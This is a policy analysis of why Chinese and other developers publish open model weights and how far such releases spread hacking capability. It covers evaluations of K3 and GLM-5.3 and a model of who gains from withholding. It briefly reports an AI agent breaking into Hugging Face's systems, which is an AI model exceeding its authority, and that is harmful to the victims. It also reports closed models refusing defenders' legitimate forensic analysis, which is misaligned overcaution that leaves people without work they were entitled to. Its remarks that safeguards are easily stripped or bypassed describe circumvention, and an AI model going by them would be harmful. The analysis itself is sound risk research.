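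This pattern deserves only modest confidence. Even if each of the four features were rated only high or low, there would be sixteen possible combinations, and there are only seven past cases, so many other rules would fit them equally well. Hindsight also affects the ratings. Microblogs look like a serious threat partly because Beijing treated them as one, and an observer in 2010 might have rated the threat much lower. The selection of cases is also skewed, because famous bans are easier to remember than technologies that officials never thought about.

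The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations. Economic value alone doesn't protect an open technology, as Sina's experience shows. Nor does a long period of tolerance, since the state allowed mining for a decade and microblogs for four years before restricting them. There is also little sign that Beijing first tolerated any of these technologies to gain influence abroad. OSW argues that Chinese open-source software later helped spread Chinese technology in developing countries, but officials had already backed it for other reasons. DeepSeek followed the same pattern.

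A state that changes its mind about open weights cannot recall them, because copies are already on other people's machines. Beijing had more control in most of the earlier cases. When it turned against Weibo's prominent users, it could delete their accounts. It could also cut off the miners' electricity and withhold a licence from ByteDance, whose algorithm was still on the company's own servers. Linux and RISC-V cannot be recalled either, but this never troubled Beijing, because China had not created them and wanted guaranteed access to them.

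This difference could lead officials to act earlier than they did with Weibo or mining, because they cannot allow a release, watch what happens for several years and then reverse it. Alternatively, they might see less point in acting at all, since a ban would leave every earlier model in circulation and give up the benefits of the next one. Fast progress favours the second response for commercial purposes, because few customers want a two-year-old model, but a dangerous ability remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

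## Whether other authoritarian governments behave the same way

Open-weight releases have continued in China under conditions that a democracy could also meet, so one-party rule may have little to do with them. Comparing China with other authoritarian states that build models, and with democracies whose companies trail the leaders, can help test this. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Russia have all published weights, though none of their models came as close to the frontier as the best Chinese ones.

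The comparison with China is imperfect because Moonshot and DeepSeek are private companies, and Beijing only has to decide whether to stop their releases. In the Gulf, and at Russia's largest bank, the state owns or funds the developer, so these governments release models through their own institutions rather than only permitting releases.

### Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi, the richest of the monarchies that form the UAE, published a large model a few months before Alibaba published its first Qwen. On 25 May 2023 the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council made Falcon 40B, a 40-billion-parameter model built by its Technology Innovation Institute (TII), available for research and commercial use, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). The council's investment arm offered to back viable ideas from people who used the model, so part of the aim was evidently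 to attract business.

TII published a model with 180 billion parameters that September, but has since concentrated on small ones. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, has 11 billion parameters, and Epoch AI's *Falcon 2 11B* ranked it 33rd of 61 models at its release. Falcon H1R, released in January 2026, has 7 billion, according to Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). The newspaper Al Bayan reported that TII launched three more models in October 2026, including one called Falcon Emirati.

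Abu Dhabi's largest models now come from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). On 3 September 2026 IFM released K2 Horizon, a family of six models unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. They range from 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a watch, to 375 billion. MBZUAI (2026) announced them under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone sell them as a service, whereas Moonshot requires a separate agreement for that with K3. The university also said it was publishing the training data and code, which Chinese developers usually keep private, but the largest model's card listed both as still to come.

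That card, IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, gives a fair idea of how far K2 Horizon was from the frontier. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger American open model, did no better than K2 Horizon on any test where IFM lists both scores. But Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June, beat K2 Horizon on 14 of 17 tests. GLM-5.2 was more than three months behind the closed leaders on one index, so K2 Horizon was probably at least six months behind them.

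The gap looks wider on the index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points* (2026), K2 Horizon scored 47 on its launch day, 30 points more than its predecessor. By October, Artificial Analysis had made the index harder, and K2 Horizon's score had fallen to 31 (*Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*). Moonshot's newest model scored 55 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

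Eric Xing, who founded IFM and heads MBZUAI, said the release should show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive", according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). He also described the UAE as a country that had decided to build AI and not wait for it. In January, MBZUAI (2026) used stronger language about an earlier model, K2 Think V2, calling it a milestone for the country's "technological sovereignty". Its partners on that model were Cerebras, an American chipmaker, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so an official responsible for state security was close to the decision to publish.

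### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia opened a small model and kept a stronger one closed. The government's Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) began testing an Arabic chatbot called ALLaM in May 2023. A year later it offered the model to businesses through IBM's cloud platform, and IBM (2024) described it as open source "with optional AUP" (acceptable-use policy). SDAIA built the versions from that period on Meta's Llama 2, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM*.

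In early 2025, SDAIA released a 7-billion-parameter version of ALLaM on Hugging Face, making it available to developers worldwide, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Lists ALLaM 7B Arabic Language Model on Hugging Face*. SDAIA trained this version from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed English and Arabic, according to its model card, *ALLaM 7B Instruct preview*.

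Humain, a national AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, took over ALLaM in May 2025. It used a 34-billion-parameter version for Humain Chat, which *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* describes as "a closed conversational web service". MEA Tech Watch's *Saudi Arabia to Launch ‘Allam’* says the intended audience is the world's 350 million Arabic speakers.

ALLaM counts against the theory that companies behind the leaders publish their models because they have no better use for them. Humain was much further behind than Alibaba has ever been, yet it kept its stronger model for its own service. It presumably thought a chatbot fluent in Saudi and Egyptian dialects could find users without being the best at mathematics.

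### Russia

The Russian state owns just over half of Sber, which has published the largest models of any authoritarian country except China. In November 2025 Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, with 702 billion parameters, and a much smaller model. It published image, video and speech models at the same time, all under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, according to Business Report (2025). In July 2026 it released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, with 432 billion parameters, under the same licence.

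*GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's model card, compares the Russian model with DeepSeek V3.2 on 15 tests. GigaChat averaged 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0, but GigaChat was weaker at agentic work. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests whether a model can work through a computer's command line, it scored 13.5 and DeepSeek scored 29.2. V3.2 dates from December 2025, and DeepSeek had replaced it with V4 by the time Sber nearly matched its average. On Sber's own figures, the best Russian open model was about seven months behind a Chinese open model and further behind the leading American models.

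Sber's main stated reason is independence. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, by salute-developers, states that the models were trained from scratch, "without relying on foreign base weights". Sber had good reason to want independence, because sanctions restrict chip sales to Russia and OpenAI does not offer its services there. Anton Frolov, who runs the bank's generative AI work, also hoped that its models would become a foundation for products "far beyond Sber" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*).

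Russia has its own weights, but it relied on Chinese companies' open work and American hardware to produce them. Sber describes the design as its own, though it combines a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with another that Alibaba had already used in an open Qwen model. According to *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released*, Sber's engineers also wrote some of the training software in CUDA, so they evidently trained on Nvidia chips.

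There is little sign yet that Sber's GigaChat models have influence abroad. Hugging Face counted 1,308 downloads in a month for the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. That count leaves out Sber's other versions and any copies Russian companies may get elsewhere, but Qwen's downloads run into the billions.

Yandex, a private Russian technology company, has been less open with its best models. In 2022 it published YaLM, a 100-billion-parameter model, under the Apache licence. In 2025 it published an 8-billion-parameter version of YandexGPT 5 but kept the stronger Pro version for its own services, much as Humain did.

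### Models for Central and Southeast Asia

Most other authoritarian governments adapt models published by others. The clearest case in Central Asia is Kazakhstan, where a research institute at the state-founded Nazarbayev University released a Kazakh model based on Llama in December 2024. Singapore publishes models for Southeast Asian languages, the latest of which is based on Qwen. Its ruling party has governed since 1959, though whether the country counts as authoritarian is debatable. A government takes almost no risk by releasing an adapted model, because the underlying model was already public.

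Abu Dhabi has made models for other countries too. MBZUAI lists a Hindi model called Nanda and a Kazakh one called Sherkala among the UAE's open models. This effort is closer to the influence that Zhang and Xu hope China will gain than anything Sber has done, since the UAE is offering foreigners models in their own languages.

### What these governments lack

Scarce chips can't explain openness in the Gulf. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Liang Wenfeng thought the largest training runs would need 50,000. Abu Dhabi can also afford its own servers, so it doesn't need others to run its models.

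The Gulf states are short of researchers and customers. IFM has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi, and a team of only 40 researchers with doctorates built ALLaM in Saudi Arabia. Publishing a model introduces a little-known institute to people it might hire, as it did for Zhipu. The UAE also loses few sales this way, because it has only about 11 million people. MBZUAI does not give recruitment as a reason for openness, but it advertises its success in drawing staff from the world's leading AI centres.

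Russia's situation is closer to China's, with a large home market and restricted access to chips. But Sber gains much less from publication than Moonshot does, since hardly anyone abroad hosts GigaChat. The benefit is to Russian companies, which can run the model on their own machines. Sber made the model about 40% smaller between versions, so they need less hardware to run it.

The argument about censorship probably applies to Russia and the Gulf monarchies too. They also punish people for what they post, whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a private copy of Falcon doesn't let anyone reach the public. But the official statements don't discuss this. It is also unclear whether these governments would stop publishing their models if the models became dangerous, because none has yet had a model strong enough to require that decision.

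### Democracies that want open weights

Democratic governments give many of the same reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House argued that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. It wanted leading open models based on American values. Zhang and Xu make nearly the same argument for China. The White House also let developers decide whether to publish their models, as the chair of the Shanghai conference did a year later. Daniels and Dohmen want Washington to go further and give companies incentives to adopt permissive licences.

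Democracies also fund open models with public money. In September 2025, Swiss public universities published Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters, along with its training data, four months before Abu Dhabi did the same with K2 Think V2, a model of the same size. In India, Sarvam received computing capacity from a government programme and released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists the Sarvam models beside releases from the American startup Arcee and the Canadian company Cohere. Sovereignty, language and national prestige evidently appeal to democratic and authoritarian governments alike.

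Large American companies that trail the leaders also release open weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, saying that customers wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them to their own data (Amazon, 2026). Like Alibaba, Amazon sells cloud computing, so it can profit from a free model. On Amazon's private set of software tasks, Ergo solved 65% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 59%, while the closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI solved 85% and 81%. On Raschka's index, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release, about three months further behind than the best Chinese open model.

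China's lead in open models is fairly new. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024, closer than DeepSeek-R1 or Kimi K3 were at their releases. Of the releases Raschka highlights, only K3.1 Pro has come closer. By April 2026, however, the three strongest open-weight models were all Chinese, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

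### Regime type or position

Sorting developers by position and by type of government makes the comparison easier to see.

| | Democracy | Authoritarian state |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed | No case |
| Behind | Amazon, Nvidia, Mistral and Sarvam publish strong models | Moonshot, DeepSeek, IFM and Sber publish strong models; ByteDance, Baidu and Humain keep theirs closed |

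Some developers behind the frontier release open models under both democratic and authoritarian governments. No developer in an authoritarian country is at the frontier, so the American leaders can only be compared with authoritarian followers. Within the United States, where all the companies have the same government, the leading companies keep their models closed and several of those behind release open ones. Being behind therefore predicts openness better than regime type does.

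A company with the best model can charge for tasks that only its model can do, while followers can compete for everything else. One investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expected open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. Interconnects adds that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". On this account, followers will have a reason to publish their models for as long as they remain behind.

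Still, a developer's competitive position only loosely predicts whether it releases open weights. ByteDance and Humain are behind and keep their models closed, and Meta has changed its release policy more than once while behind. A better predictor may be whether a developer can find paying customers without releasing the weights, which is easier for ByteDance than for Chinese startups. Counting countries would hide this, because much of the variation is between companies under the same government.

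Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, and China is the only authoritarian state whose models come that close. Evidence from the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Russia can therefore show that their governments like publishing models well behind the frontier, but not that they would publish one as strong as K3.

The empty cell in the table, an authoritarian country in the lead, matters most because regime type could make a large difference there. An authoritarian government could forbid a release that a democratic one would find hard to stop. The closest hints come from recommendation algorithms and solar technology, where China leads and Beijing has imposed or proposed export controls. But American companies closed their leading models without a government order, so a leading Chinese company might also stop publishing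 its models before Beijing told it to.

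## How far open release spreads dangerous capabilities

When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, a hospital, a rival government and a ransomware gang can all download them. Whether the release makes the world more dangerous depends on what these groups could already do and whether they can put the weights to use. Beijing's motives for allowing a release don't affect the danger, but it can prevent that danger by stopping the release.

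### Marginal risk

A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with published tools. It depends on how much sooner the release gives a capability to people who lacked it, and on whether they have the skill and hardware to use it. An American intelligence agency gains nothing from Kimi K3 because it can already use stronger models. A criminal group that Anthropic would ban from Claude may get the capability several months sooner. A teenager with a laptop can download the model at the same time as the criminals but can't run it.

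The marginal risk of a release also depends on who is deciding. Moonshot can argue that if it withheld a model, Zhipu would soon publish one just as good, and Zhipu can argue the same about Moonshot. Each release looks almost harmless, though together they make a strong model available to anyone. Beijing can't use this argument because it could stop both companies, so the marginal risk of its permission depends on what developers outside China publish.

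Amazon's Ergo trailed the best Chinese open model by about three months on a general index. This suggests that if Chinese releases stopped but American companies kept publishing, people would wait roughly three months longer for open weights of a given strength. American companies might publish less without Chinese competition, though, and they might be more reluctant than Moonshot or Zhipu to publish a model that is good at hacking.

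### A model of who has to wait

People who want to withhold a model usually say that this buys time for defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, published a mathematical model of when that is true. In it, a laboratory has already built a model that is useful for both attack and defence. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare chooses between four policies:

- controlled access, where the laboratory keeps the model behind an API or gives it only to approved users
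- a defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model before the public does
- safeguarded open weights, published with the default refusals in place
- minimally restricted open weights, published with almost no refusals

Commey divides users into sophisticated adversaries, who can get around a restriction; opportunistic adversaries, who use whatever is easy to get; and the many scattered defenders who maintain and protect software. If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for an adequate substitute, meaning another model good enough for the task. They might steal one, train a copy on a closed model's outputs, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign company to publish its weights.

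Each group finds a substitute at a yearly rate, written λ, and waits 1/λ years on average. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Publication ends the wait at once, so the capability it adds for that group, measured t years later, is

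added capability = q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to the group. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication adds more for the one that would have waited longer. Commey's main result follows from this. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

The defenders' advantage is small, even by Commey's own numbers. The model is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), and publication helps adversaries more for about the first seven months. Three months after publication, adversaries have gained 0.87 and defenders 0.80. After a year, defenders have gained 0.47 and adversaries 0.43. A laboratory that expects a rival to catch up within a few months should care most about the early period.

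Besides faster adversaries, Commey's comparison of policies counts the benefits of open models, such as privacy and competition, the harm that opportunistic users do, and a one-off loss because nobody can recall published copies. With the illustrative numbers, the best policy is a defender-first window of about 1.7 years, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards and well ahead of controlled access. Across 2,048 other combinations of numbers, safeguarded open weights came first in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 32% of cases with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones.

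### If a rival publishes four months later

Commey includes foreign releases in the rate at which people find substitutes. A simpler version with a fixed date shows the effect of a rival. Suppose a company could publish a model today that will be useful for two years. While the weights are public, defenders use them to prevent 3 units of harm a month, and opportunistic criminals use them to cause 2. Publishing also causes a lasting loss of 40 units, because somebody may eventually use a copy for something terrible. A hostile state already has an equally good model, so it can do the same harm whatever the company decides.

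Without a rival, publishing gains 1 unit a month for 24 months and loses 40, so withholding is better by 16. If a rival will publish equally capable weights after four months, copies will exist whatever the company does, so the lasting loss of 40 no longer affects the choice. Publishing today then gains 1 unit a month for four months, so it is better by 4.

| Harm from criminals each month | No rival | Rival publishes after four months |
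|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Withholding better by 16 | Publishing better by 4 |
| 5 units | Withholding better by 88 | Withholding better by 8 |

If criminals cause 5 units of harm a month, withholding is still the better choice even with a rival, but its advantage over release is less than a tenth of what it would be without one. A rival a few months behind therefore removes most of the value of withholding, but doesn't always make release the better choice.

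In this example, the rival is certain to release its model whatever the company does. That assumption is reasonable for a startup in a crowded market, but much less so for a government that could stop both companies, or for two companies that each cite the other's release to justify their own.

Commey's main result also depends on attackers and defenders finding substitutes independently of each other, which rules out an event that reaches both at once, such as a rival's public release. If most attackers and defenders would get their substitute from the same upload to Hugging Face, neither group would wait longer than the other. Attackers could then be faster only if they had private routes such as theft.

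The basic version also lets everyone use published weights immediately. When Commey allowed for delays, publishing at once with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders started using the weights sooner than sophisticated adversaries. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, which assesses AI risks, doubts that they do, saying in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware crew can.

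The assumed benefits of openness affect the ranking even more than the speed of adversaries does. Controlled access ranked first in 31.5% of cases when Commey set those benefits in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5% when they were in the highest. Nobody has measured these benefits, or the rates at which real attackers and defenders find substitutes. The model helps identify what one would need to know, but it can't show whether Moonshot should have published K3.

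### What testers found

The British and American institutes' evaluation of K3 included ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

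The other test simulated a company network of about 20 machines, with an attack path of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one used in the test, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a guaranteed attack path.

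The gap between K3 and the American models is also smaller in practice than these scores suggest. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal who pays for the public versions gets them with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not present a similar obstacle.

The finding that K3 could not take full control mattered less three weeks later, when Zhipu launched GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu built the model by further training GLM-5.2 and reported that its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. Zhipu wanted a model that could find flaws and did not expect its ability to exploit them to improve so quickly.

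Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted in April because of the model's hacking ability. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, also found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude.

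Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has a commercial interest in the view that open weights are dangerous. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the best at hacking among the open-weight models it compared. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading models.

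There is much less evidence about biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology knowledge test, where people averaged 22.6%, according to a Chinese summary of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Neither result measures whether a model would help someone succeed in a laboratory, which marginal risk depends on.

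### How many months the models trail

Several testers have estimated how far Chinese models lag, both in hacking and overall. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks. CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, combines several tests into one score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI, used a similar combined index.

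| Tester | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by EconoTimes | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

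Open-weight models appear to trail the frontier in hacking by roughly four to seven months. CAISI's and Barry's estimates for the same model differ by two or three months, presumably because they combine different tests. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed. The two estimates for GLM-5.2 suggest it was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability.

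UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and GLM-5.3 appeared about five months later. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it.

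Commey gives a formula for the chance that a typical selected defender has protection in place before an adversary finds a substitute and before the public release:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Here μ is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes and τ is the length of the window in years. With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, the chance is about 55% for a five-month window. It would be about 9% for the two weeks that Zhipu gave vetted security partners before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. The real rates are unknown, but probably few organisations could find and fix flaws and update their software in two weeks.

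The lag in months matters less once a model can do something dangerous. The CNAS report *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is a threat whether or not an American model is better. This is right about the level of danger. But marginal risk also depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for the capability, so a government deciding whether to allow a release needs both measures.

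### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security material in the training data and to security tasks in the later, trial-and-error stage of training. For the version it planned to publish, it removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

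Moonshot compared the published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar one trained on the full data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, with normal protections switched on. Each model had three attempts per flaw to gain control of the program. The version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the published version on 81.0%. K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

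The published model failed on 19% of tasks, twice the full version's 9.5%. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the 57.5-point gain over the predecessor. Andreas Maier (2026) points out in a newsletter about the release that 81% is still a high score for a model anyone can download. A model that is very good at programming seems to be good at attacking programs even if its developer doesn't train it to attack them.

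Moonshot's comparison covers only the model as published. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on security material, and the comparison does not measure how much capability that would restore. Moonshot also ran the test internally. Even so, few companies have published a direct comparison of a model trained with and without dangerous material.

Moonshot said it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). By this it means that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been on sale for at least three months. Moonshot is judging marginal risk against closed models, which is the wrong baseline for criminals, the users who matter most here. Anthropic and OpenAI can identify and ban a criminal who misuses their models, so the best tool available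 to that criminal may be the strongest open-weight model. A release can therefore satisfy Moonshot's rule and still give criminals much more hacking capability than they had before.

### Who can run the models

The Zhipu engineer's claim that publication changes little, reported by Cheung and Wang, assumes that hardly anyone has the hardware to run such models. This is true of the full-size K3, since Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Webster argues that attackers also need skill.

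The engineer's own company, Zhipu, has weakened the argument by publishing smaller models. GLM-5.3 scores higher than K3 on ExploitBench with 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3. Stored at four bits each, they take up roughly 380 gigabytes, which fits easily on a single server with eight chips. Zhipu also published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, under a licence that allows almost any use. At the same precision, it would take up about 160 gigabytes and fit on one of the newest chips. Zhipu's published results don't establish that Flash is as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, but it is a strong programming model that a small company or a well-funded gang could run.

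Renting a hosted model is cheaper still. Using developers' advertised prices, UK AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far than the others. On the tasks that both Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro 28 cents. A private copy costs more than a hosted model unless its owner uses it heavily. Hosts can monitor use, but a criminal needs to find only one that doesn't look closely.

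Small models will probably close the rest of the gap. Epoch AI found that they trail the frontier by a year or less. If that continues and also holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview by the spring of 2027. It could take longer, because Epoch AI's finding covers general ability, and GLM-5.2's results on separate tasks and on simulated networks suggest that open models fall further behind when an attack needs many steps.

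The skill needed for an attack is falling too. K3 completed a 32-step attack once without human help, and GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's scenarios. An attacker using such a model still has to choose a target, get into the network and turn the access into money, but needs less expertise for the steps in between. The engineer's claim therefore applies to the largest model on the day of its release and becomes less true every month afterwards.

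It will be hard to know when the barrier has gone, because nobody keeps a register of private copies of open-weight models. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can run the same open-weight models, and sometimes they can't get equivalent help elsewhere. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later identified the main cause as an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions to work out what had happened. They first tried closed models through commercial APIs, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff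 finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which kept the sensitive records inside the company.

This is a real benefit, but a single case can't show how often it occurs. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often closed models refuse legitimate defenders, or how long it takes to get an exemption. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers this overstated and thinks companies should not publish dangerous capabilities.

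In Zhipu's own testing, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. This ability makes software safer if maintainers fix the flaws before attackers find and exploit them, but many old projects have no maintainers.

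### China's own exposure

The flaws Zhipu found were in operating systems, browser engines and network software that Chinese banks and ministries also use. A government that lets its companies publish strong hacking models therefore puts its own networks at risk. China's commerce ministry evidently sees the danger, since its draft export list would ban exporting AI tools for generating malware.

The risk to China from releasing model weights depends on the attacker. Chinese open-weight models add almost nothing to the United States' existing ability to attack Chinese networks. Smaller hostile states and criminal gangs have more to gain, because American companies can refuse them service, but no one can take away a copy of GLM-5.3 they have already downloaded.

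Chinese defenders also gain something, because American developers don't sell their strongest models in China. Without a Chinese model, they would, on Commey's account, have a long wait for similar capabilities. But Beijing could give a model to its own banks, power companies and security firms without letting Zhipu publish it to the world. Because Beijing already tells Chinese companies what to do, it could arrange a defender-first window more easily than most governments could, and make it last much longer than two weeks. The needs of Chinese defenders are therefore a reason to build such models and share them at home, but only a weak reason to publish them.

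Most of the harm from a published model could fall outside China. Commey observes that a company may release too much when it gains customers and reputation while other people suffer the harm from misuse. The same reasoning applies to governments. If a gang uses Chinese weights to shut down a hospital in Brazil, Beijing suffers little unless someone traces the attack to the model and blames China. A government that weighed only its own losses, whether authoritarian or democratic, would allow releases that do more harm than good worldwide.

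## What open release does to safety norms

If most of the harm from published weights falls abroad, Beijing has little reason to limit releases unless other governments bargain for it. Such bargains and companies' voluntary decisions to hold models back both depend on shared expectations about when a developer should publish, which Chinese releases are changing. Critics think the releases make everyone else's caution pointless. Supporters answer that outsiders can inspect open models and use them for defence. China has also begun to write safety rules that other countries might share.

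### Caution with a follower close behind

A closed laboratory can stage access to a dangerous model, for example by letting defenders use it first, and then release it more widely. It can also restrict access, keeping the model from most people indefinitely. Commey treats OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 in 2019 as the classic case of a developer using delay as a safety measure.

A lab that trails the leader can undercut the leader's safety restrictions by publishing its own model's weights, as Zhipu did to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview when it released GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of compute. Anthropic had given up sales to keep hacking ability like Mythos Preview's from people who would misuse it, and Zhipu's release ended most of that benefit.

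Published weights can also free companies from written commitments. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, wrote a template that companies can adapt for their safety policies. It includes a duty to protect unreleased weights, for example by encrypting them and limiting which employees can access them. But the duty lapses for a model weaker than an open-weight model already on the market, presumably because a thief could download the better one. A company with such a policy would have to guard fewer of its older models each time Moonshot or Zhipu published a stronger open-weight model. METR drew the template mainly from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and does not necessarily consider it ideal.

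A competitor's open release undermines staged access less than it undermines restricted access. If defenders need four months to fix the flaws a model can find, and the competitor needs five months to catch up, defenders finish before the competitor publishes. Restricted access is meant to keep an ability, such as detailed help with growing a pathogen, from the public permanently, so it fails as soon as one competitor releases that ability.

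Chinese companies are only one reason these norms are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored AI companies' policies for handling severe risks. The median score was between 16% and 21% on each of four parts, from identifying risks to governing them. Some companies had also made their commitments less specific without a clear justification, which a rival's open release does not force them to do.

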